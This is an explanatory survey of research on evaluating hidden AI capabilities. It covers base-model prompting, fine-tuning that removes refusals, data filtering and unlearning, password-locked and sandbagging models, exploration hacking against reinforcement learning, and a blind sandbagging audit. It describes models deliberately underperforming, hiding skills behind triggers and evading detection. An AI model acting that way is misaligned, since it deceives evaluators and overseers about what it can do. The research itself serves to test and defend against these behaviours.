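Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the open model Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The base model scored 42%, and a version trained from it with reinforcement learning scored 75%. They then started every base-model response with the same two tokens: a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". The base model's score rose to 78%, with no change to its weights and no worked examples. For Qwen3-14B, a different fixed opening raised the base model's score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its version trained with reinforcement learning.

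Almost all of the base Olmo model's 33-point deficit came from under-elicitation. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the useful opening from 14% to 65%. Given the same preceding text, the two versions mostly predicted similar tokens after the first two positions. Longer answers don't explain the improvement, since some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below the unaided base model.

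The researchers chose the opening without using an answer key. They took 20 openings that the base model was likely to produce, sampled 16 responses per opening on each of 30 training problems, and measured how much the final answers disagreed. Their measure was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of responses that give answer *a*. If all 16 agree, *H* is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1. The opening with the lowest average entropy scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings tested on Olmo. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, but this method lets an evaluator choose a prompt without fitting it to the test.

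"Okay" works because it began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo saw late in pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, the accuracy of responses forced to begin with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. Their experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Commercial models go through several stages of training, and some of these may teach skills that no opening can bring out in a base model.

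Another experiment suggests that ordinary prompts can miss much of a base model's ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with rewards assigned at random. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.3% before training. Its scores ranged from zero to 91.5% across eight training runs with a mathematics template, and from 43% to 51% across eight runs without it. Because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the best run probably drew out ability that the original test had missed. But the average with the template was only about 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. The difference between training with and without the template was not statistically significant for either model after correction for multiple tests.

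The gap is smaller and less consistent on simple facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, probes trained on each model's own hidden states were more accurate for the instruction-tuned Llama than for the base model on four of the six sets of statements, by up to almost 14 points, and less accurate on the other two, by up to 4 points. The probes test whether the hidden states separate true statements from false ones, which is easier than answering a technical question.

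None of these are tests of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues ran WMDP and reported how closely its scores followed general capability, but they gave no matched scores for base and tuned versions. Among tuned models, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.88 for the three subjects, and the study's overall findings changed little with base models. Scores from either kind of model can therefore roughly rank models by hazardous knowledge, but the correlation doesn't measure the gap between a base model and its own tuned version. That gap is probably small on multiple-choice recall and large on problems that need long reasoning, but confirming this would require running the two-by-two design on a hazard test.

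### Base models can refuse too

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* says that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but it found that part of the mechanism behind refusal exists before tuning. The researchers took the refusal direction from four tuned models and measured how strongly it appeared in the hidden states of the matching base models. It appeared strongly for harmful prompts and weakly for harmless ones, much as in the tuned models. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

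Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using prompts laid out as conversations. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their tuned versions, while both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the instruction-tuned version. Both teams identified refusals by set phrases, so they may have missed some that used other words.

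The studies also differ over whether base and tuned models refuse by the same mechanism. Kissane and colleagues made base models refuse more by adding a tuned model's refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* computed a direction from the base model and found that it barely resembled the tuned model's direction and had little effect on the tuned model's refusals of harmful requests. Both results could be true if a base model represents harmfulness in the way that its tuned version later uses, but refuses too inconsistently for researchers to recover the same direction from the base model alone.

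Base models may refuse requests because their training data contained conversations with chatbots. A comment below Kissane's post quotes Qwen2's technical report as saying that the model's pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Developers also filter pretraining data, which may make refusals more likely. Neither practice fully explains the results, because LLaMA 1's data predates ChatGPT's release and the model still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its tuned version, and when the researchers artificially strengthened them, the model often replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

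The prompt may cause some refusals. Human assistants sometimes decline requests, so a base model that continues a conversation with an "Assistant" may predict that this one will too. Another comment on the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only speaker labels. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Wang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Olmo. The base model produced harmful content for between almost none and more than 40% of unsafe prompts, depending on how the response began. A base model's refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

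Developers can also build safety training into pretraining on purpose, so a base model may already have had some. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate on a test of harmful completions was 9.89% for an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained this way.

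Teaching a base model to follow instructions doesn't guarantee compliance either. The 2026 research on helpful-only models found that some base models often refuse harmful requests even when their instruction training used only harmless mathematics.

### When a base checkpoint is informative

A base model is most useful for tests of knowledge, particularly when the tuned model refuses many questions and no helpful-only version exists. A high base-model score, corrected for guessing, is good evidence that the model learned the material in pretraining. If the tuned model scores much lower on the same questions in the same format, refusals are the first explanation to check.

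A low base score is much weaker evidence. Before concluding that the model lacks an ability, an evaluator would need to try several formats, use separate questions to choose among them, and count refusals and unreadable answers. Even then, the score wouldn't reflect any ability added by later training. Olmo's 42% would have been a poor estimate of what the same model could do with a better opening or after reinforcement learning.

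For long agent tasks, a helpful-only model is usually a better choice than the base model because it has learned to follow instructions and use tools. The base model is still worth testing if its weights are public, since an attacker could train it for the task without undoing the developer's safety training.

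## Does safety training remove a capability or hide it?

How much an attacker gains by training away a model's refusals depends on whether the model still has the knowledge those refusals withhold. It usually does, because refusal training changes a model's answers far more than its knowledge. Keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data has protected small models better than refusal training, but no experiment shows that it makes it impossible to teach a model a dangerous subject.

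### Three cases

A model that doesn't answer a question may know the answer and refuse to give it, may lack the answer but be able to learn it with modest further training, or may never have learned the material and need much more training.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by retraining the model in two stages, first only to comply with requests and then on the subject. In the earlier formula, *k*(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*), the first stage lowers the refusal rate *r*, and the second raises *k*, the share of questions the model can answer. The table gives the result that would point to each case.

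| Test | Knows but refuses | Could learn with modest training | Never learned, costly to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, released model | Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Open questions, released model | Mostly refusals | Refusals or wrong answers | Refusals or wrong answers |
| Open questions, after compliance training | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
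| Open questions, after modest subject training | Little further gain | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |

Real results are harder to classify. If the compliance examples contain facts needed for the test, a higher score may reflect new learning. A score near chance also has to appear in several formats before it can be trusted. The boundary between the last two columns depends on the attacker's budget, because training that is "modest" for a government may be out of reach for an individual.

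### Refusals fall while knowledge stays

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. They tested each model on the chemistry part of WMDP before and after fine-tuning, using both the usual multiple-choice format and 39 open questions. They had GPT-4o write the open questions by turning multiple-choice items into requests a malicious user might make, then kept those that a safety classifier judged unsafe. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

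| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended refusals | Open-ended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 → 23 | 74 → 8 | 15 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 → 29 | 84 → 3 | 18 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 52 | 80 → 8 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 → 64 | 46 → 8 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 → 66 | 64 → 21 | 15 → 23 |

Refusals fell sharply in every model, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The two smallest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to preserve. The three larger models clearly had some knowledge and kept it. The helpful-only Llama 3.3 70B still refused about a fifth of the open questions.

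Open-ended accuracy, in the last column, is harder to explain. If refusals had been hiding correct answers, it should have risen as refusals fell, but it rose in only one model, by the equivalent of three questions, and fell in three others. Bowen and colleagues have little confidence in these figures, partly because the automated grader gave inconsistent results. For the original Llama 3.2 3B, it recorded 84% of questions as refused and 18% as answered correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. So the experiment shows that the larger models could still recognise right answers once they had stopped refusing, but not that they could write them.

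Bowen and colleagues put the same 39 questions to four closed models from 2024. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15% of them, and GPT-4o with 50%. The researchers had no access to unrestricted versions, so they used multiple-choice accuracy as a lower bound on capability. Accuracy was 70–75% for o1 and GPT-4o, about 55% for Claude and about 45% for Gemini. The two OpenAI models therefore had similar knowledge but very different refusal rates. If a regulator considered a capability score of 60% too high, neither of them would be acceptable with its weights published, but o1 might still be acceptable behind an API, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first.

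Refusals are still cheap to remove from much newer models. In April 2026, an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, reported cutting refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing. A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers, but the low cost shows that refusals do little to protect a model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models specifically to disable their safeguards.

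### What safety training changes inside a model

Safety training may still do more than add refusals to an otherwise unchanged model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight in three tuned models contributed to harmful answers. They then set the most important ones to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even in tests where the models couldn't refuse. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions.

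The separation was much clearer in safety-tuned models than in their pretrained versions. Safety training therefore seems to concentrate the production of harmful answers in a small set of weights. The researchers couldn't use the same method to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

Yet the pruned models still had the knowledge. They could recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and adversarial fine-tuning largely restored the harmful answers. But pruned models that couldn't refuse often produced incoherent text, and an evaluator who saw only that text might conclude that the model had never learned the material. Poor answers from a model trained to comply are therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge than the table of three cases suggests.

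### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, is the most thorough published attempt to separate refusal from ability. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI instead retrained the model as an attacker might, before publishing its weights in August 2025.

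OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It used two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. One rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving scores on general benchmarks. The other aimed to improve the model's abilities in biology, by training it with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on hacking exercises.

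The clearest effect of refusals came from Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that requires long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0 because it refused. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have missed this ability.

The released model, however, rarely refused questions about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so there was little hidden ability to uncover. OpenAI had identified this as the model's weakest area and built training data for it, but the retrained model still fell short of the experts. On one such test, the expert baseline was 54%, the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile.

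OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to compliance training and the browser. That makes the biology result mainly a case of a model refusing to share what it already knew, with the browser supplying some of the rest. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help.

In cybersecurity, the model never refused, so *r* was zero from the start and any gain had to come from greater ability. Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string, raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

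The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. OpenAI also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but no alternative method added more than four percentage points.

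Repeated attempts could help a patient attacker more. OpenAI estimated their effect with this formula:

chance of success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*^α)

Here *q* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how far new attempts differ from earlier ones. Attempts are independent if α is 1 and tend to fail for the same reasons if it is lower. With *q* at 10%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 65% of the time, but with α at 0.5 this falls to 28%. Fitting the formula to the real results gave an estimate of 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention.

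### What the gpt-oss result can support

The retrained gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The comparison used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology, so refusals didn't lower its scores. The retrained gpt-oss also scored about the same as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

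The retrained model had only a small advantage over other open models. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on one biology test and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on another. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might add a little to the biological capabilities already available.

However, OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with them and probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. Overstating what gpt-oss adds is the safer error for a release decision, but the absolute risk from open models may be higher than the rivals' scores indicate. OpenAI warns that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still carry open models past a dangerous level.

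The retrained model's scores may also be lower than what was achievable. The specialist training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results by dividing work among several agents. It also did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. The study is therefore strong evidence of what one well-funded attempt achieved, but it does not establish the highest scores possible.

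Its cybersecurity results are also for a model from August 2025, so they can't replace tests of later open models such as Kimi K3, which the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers.

### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to leave the model with no hidden knowledge that retraining could expose. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and general benchmark scores did not fall.

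The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining. They kept much of their resistance through 10,000 training steps, while earlier defences typically failed within a few hundred.

Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 to rent, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with $1 million or more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that better attacks than theirs probably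 exist.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when they had the passage. A filtered model might therefore fail a test without a search tool but pass it with one. The added danger may be limited, since a person with the search tool could read the passage too. But a model could still help a novice understand it.

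Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Models trained on less toxic text haven't consistently become harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. This hypothesis fits the existing results, but they didn't test it directly.

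### Why halving the biology data did so little

OpenAI's study suggests the opposite. The company had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores that was trained without that reduction. After the same compliance training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

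The two results can both be right. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, whereas OpenAI reduced the amount of related biology. If a fact appears in 200 documents, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves two chances to learn it, while halving the data leaves 100. OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini may have differed in many other ways, while O'Brien's models differed mainly in their data.

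Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, which makes results hard to compare. The evidence is better for filtering out an entire scientific field than a narrow topic within one. It is unclear whether filtering could work for cybersecurity, because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge.

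### How cheaply can a filtered model catch up?

Later research has tried to make filtering more precise. A harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences, so removing whole documents either misses those sentences or discards a lot of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models to ignore individual tokens instead. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

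An unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computing to predict medical text as badly as the study's largest model did after token filtering, and about 30 times less to match it after document filtering. Models trained with token filtering also scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, and their written answers to medical questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models.

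Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. An ordinary training step changes the weights to make the training text more predictable. After every 50 such steps, they took one in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(retained text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(medical text)

Here *θ* is the weights, *L* is the prediction error, ∇*L* is the direction that increases *L* fastest, *η* sets the size of an ordinary step and *c* makes the suppression step larger. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical articles and counted how many training tokens it needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the counts for their smallest and largest models.

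| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, the larger model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up, about 20 times the 100,000 it needed with document filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what that model saw in pretraining.

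This looks inconsistent with the resistance that O'Brien's team observed through 305 million tokens. The models, subjects and filters differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the studies measured success. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts that an exam would test. O'Brien's team instead measured answers to questions. An evaluator could therefore put the same filtered model in the "could learn" column by one measure and the "costly to teach" column by the other. For dangerous capabilities, performance on questions or tasks is the more relevant measure.

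The results for medical questions were also less impressive than the token counts. In a longer attack on the two largest models, suppression kept its advantage over document filtering but had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end. Nobody has shown that any of these methods still works at the scale of a current frontier model.

Specialised biology models raise the same question. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded some viral genomes from its training data. Researchers later found that fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that these researchers had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

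Filtering also depends on finding the hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that trains a model to store hazardous knowledge in designated weights, which the developer then deletes. Knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text can also end up in those weights, so this approach may work despite labelling errors that would make filtering fail.

### Does unlearning remove anything?

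Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge after pretraining. It complicates the three cases because a model can keep the knowledge and give wrong answers instead of refusing. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared refusal training with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. RMU scrambles a model's hidden states on hazardous text, while NPO trains the model away from giving certain answers. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-14B on open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions.

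| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Contains actionable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 |
| Refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 |

Refusal training and NPO gave almost the same share of correct answers, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model refused or tried and failed. A wrong answer can also be harmful. At least one of three judge models found actionable detail, such as materials or quantities, in 14% of RMU's responses and 17% of NPO's. Only one judge had to find such detail for a response to count, and some of it may have been too inaccurate to help anyone. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

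Fine-tuning on harmless text can test whether the unlearned knowledge is gone. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models protected with circuit breaking, which disrupts hidden states on harmful material much as RMU does, quickly began answering the hazardous questions again. The filtered models did not improve after the same training, so the Wikipedia text can't have taught the answers. Circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

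Filtering and circuit breaking can still complement each other. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a hazardous passage in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. But no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Lee and colleagues argue against removing hazardous knowledge. They trained a model to give hazardous answers only after a special token that the developer controls, and to refuse otherwise. Without the token, it refused 88% of the open hazardous questions but only 30% of neighbouring virology questions, compared with 48% of the latter for a model given ordinary refusal training. In a separate experiment, versions that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions. Using a token this way could suit a company that keeps its weights private, and the researchers exclude attackers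 who have the weights from their threat model. It is also the clearest example of developers using safety training to hide a capability on purpose, and an outside evaluator who saw only the refusals would have little idea what the model knew.

### When fine-tuning damages the model

All of these comparisons depend on the model still being able to answer coherently after fine-tuning. If it can't, measurements of harm become unreliable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the datasets required only a letter or a yes-or-no answer, and models trained on these often replied to the unsafe questions with a single letter or word.

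Such a reply helps nobody, but Llama Guard, the automated judge, labelled many of them unsafe. The researchers measured coherence with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token))

*N* is the number of tokens in the response, and *p* is the probability that GPT-2, a separate language model, assigned to each token. Higher perplexity means less natural text. Llama Guard classified a larger share of responses as harmful as perplexity rose, and its scores were recording a loss of capability as a loss of safety. The error went the other way in the earlier experiment by Budathoki's team, where the judge classified a damaged model's rambling as safe. An evaluator therefore can't assume whether incoherence will raise or lower the harm score.

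The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint and judge. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the training task kept improving. Stopping early would therefore have made fine-tuning look more dangerous than it was in the finished models. A second judge, which measured compliance instead of harm, sometimes supported a different conclusion about the same models.

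Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model performs its intended task, and reporting capability alongside safety. For malicious fine-tuning, that means testing the retrained model on harmless questions of similar difficulty and reading a sample of its answers. If its scores on harmless chemistry have dropped sharply, a low score on hazardous chemistry is better evidence of damage from the retraining than of what the original model knew.

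## Can evaluators trust their methods to find a hidden capability?

When a model still scores low after prompting and retraining, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator's methods may have missed it. Evaluators can't tell which from the score alone, so researchers test the methods on models in which they have hidden a skill. In these tests, fine-tuning on correct worked answers has usually recovered the skill. Prompting has been unreliable, and reinforcement learning has failed on some models trained to resist it.

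### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The training data combine two sets of examples:

{(*x*, weak answer to *x*)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer to *x*)}

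Here *x* is a problem. The model's score with the password shows how much skill it has. The researchers then try to reach that score without the password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express success as a recovery rate:

*R* = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the lower score to 50% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

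Greenblatt's team tested models of about 7 billion parameters, now old, on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks that needed long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. WMDP has the same format as MMLU, so if fine-tuning on a handful of its questions produces no gain, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

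Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own unlocked scores. This is a problem for tests of very advanced skills, because possibly nobody can write a good demonstration.

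If evaluators can recognise a correct answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, which ran for 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in code writing and error explanation but worked poorly in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model produced hardly any correct solutions to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 640 attempts have only about a 6% chance of including a success.

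### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which here disrupts the model's hidden states whenever the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden performance of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a prompting method that works on multiple-choice questions will also work when the model has to write its own answer.

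Tan and colleagues tried to recover hidden skills without changing model weights, testing three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. For each model, they found the direction in its hidden states that best separated honest answering from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They then set the model's position along that direction, at a single layer, to the value it has during honest answering. When the skill had been hidden by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, this recovered it in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

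The edit has to come after the layers that write the sandbagging signal but before the layers that determine the model's answer. In the circuit-broken models, many layers altered the whole hidden state, and no single-layer edit worked. Tan's team recovered those models' skills by replaying stored traces of a password. Both methods start from a known way to switch the model between honest and sandbagging behaviour, which an evaluator looking for an unknown lock wouldn't have, so they are better suited to studying how sandbagging works than to finding it.

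Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because the model generates the answers it learns from. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid the answers that would earn a reward. They then applied GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward *i* − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

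Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Jang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to choose wrong answers on WMDP's biology questions and another to choose the shortest option. Reinforcement learning raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50%, but the second's stayed flat. They attribute the difference to the shortest-option rule giving the same answer to a question every time. That may not be the whole explanation, because the second model followed the rule only about 80% of the time, and its other answers should have included some correct ones to reward.

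In a more realistic version, the model could use a search tool and had learned to search badly whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on untagged questions but lowered it on tagged ones. Fine-tuning on good examples raised accuracy on tagged questions from 80% to 98% in ten training steps. But Jang and colleagues treat this as a basic check, because evaluators may not have such examples for the skills that worry them.

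The experiment imitates the biology training in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. It shows that a model's score can stay flat under reinforcement learning for reasons other than a lack of ability. Jang's team deliberately trained their model to resist, so the experiment doesn't show that gpt-oss was resisting.

### The UK AI Security Institute's audit

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify those two.

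Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, as long as the harmless models' scores fell by no more than five points. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine hidden states, then another 80 person-hours when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

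| Model | What the red team had made | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model and at 50% or less for a harmless one. It classified one of the five models correctly without fine-tuning and two with it. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated some estimates to meet these thresholds, so the estimates are better evidence of what the team concluded about each model than of how confident it was.

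Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to copy a weaker model's token probabilities, which made its mistakes look natural. Before the blue team could fine-tune, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An automated monitor did identify Jang and colleagues' models from their final outputs alone. Those models followed underperformance strategies instead of imitating a weaker model, which may have made their errors easier to spot.

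The test model Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original Llama model as a trusted reference but still found Yew suspicious, partly because the team expected the test models to be more capable. Low scores for a model's apparent size are therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

Prompting also misled the team, which tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, looking for surprising improvements. Many produced one, but harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The team correctly suspected Oak after one prompt raised its score by eight points, but ordinary changes in layout can move a score that much.

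Oak's password was a formatting detail. The model performed badly on the hacking exercises unless the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. An evaluator whose software happened to indent by two spaces would have measured Oak's full skill without knowing that anything was hidden.

### What fine-tuning recovered in the audit

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the same test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team saw this with Cedar, but it ran out of time to try a hacking demonstration on Oak. When the researchers tried one after the game, Oak's score on the exercises rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so an evaluator can't use the size of an improvement after training to measure how much the model was hiding.

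Harmless models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, so the team kept suspecting it. On a tic-tac-toe test, most models scored almost perfectly after a single demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves they had seen. Training on the test can therefore uncover a skill, improve it or teach a shortcut.

Demonstrations from a different test were less reliable. One GPQA example raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but examples from other tests barely raised the score of Oak, which sandbagged only on those exercises. To find a capability hidden on only one task, an evaluator may need a correct demonstration of that task. For a dangerous task, that could require a rare expert and careful handling of the material.

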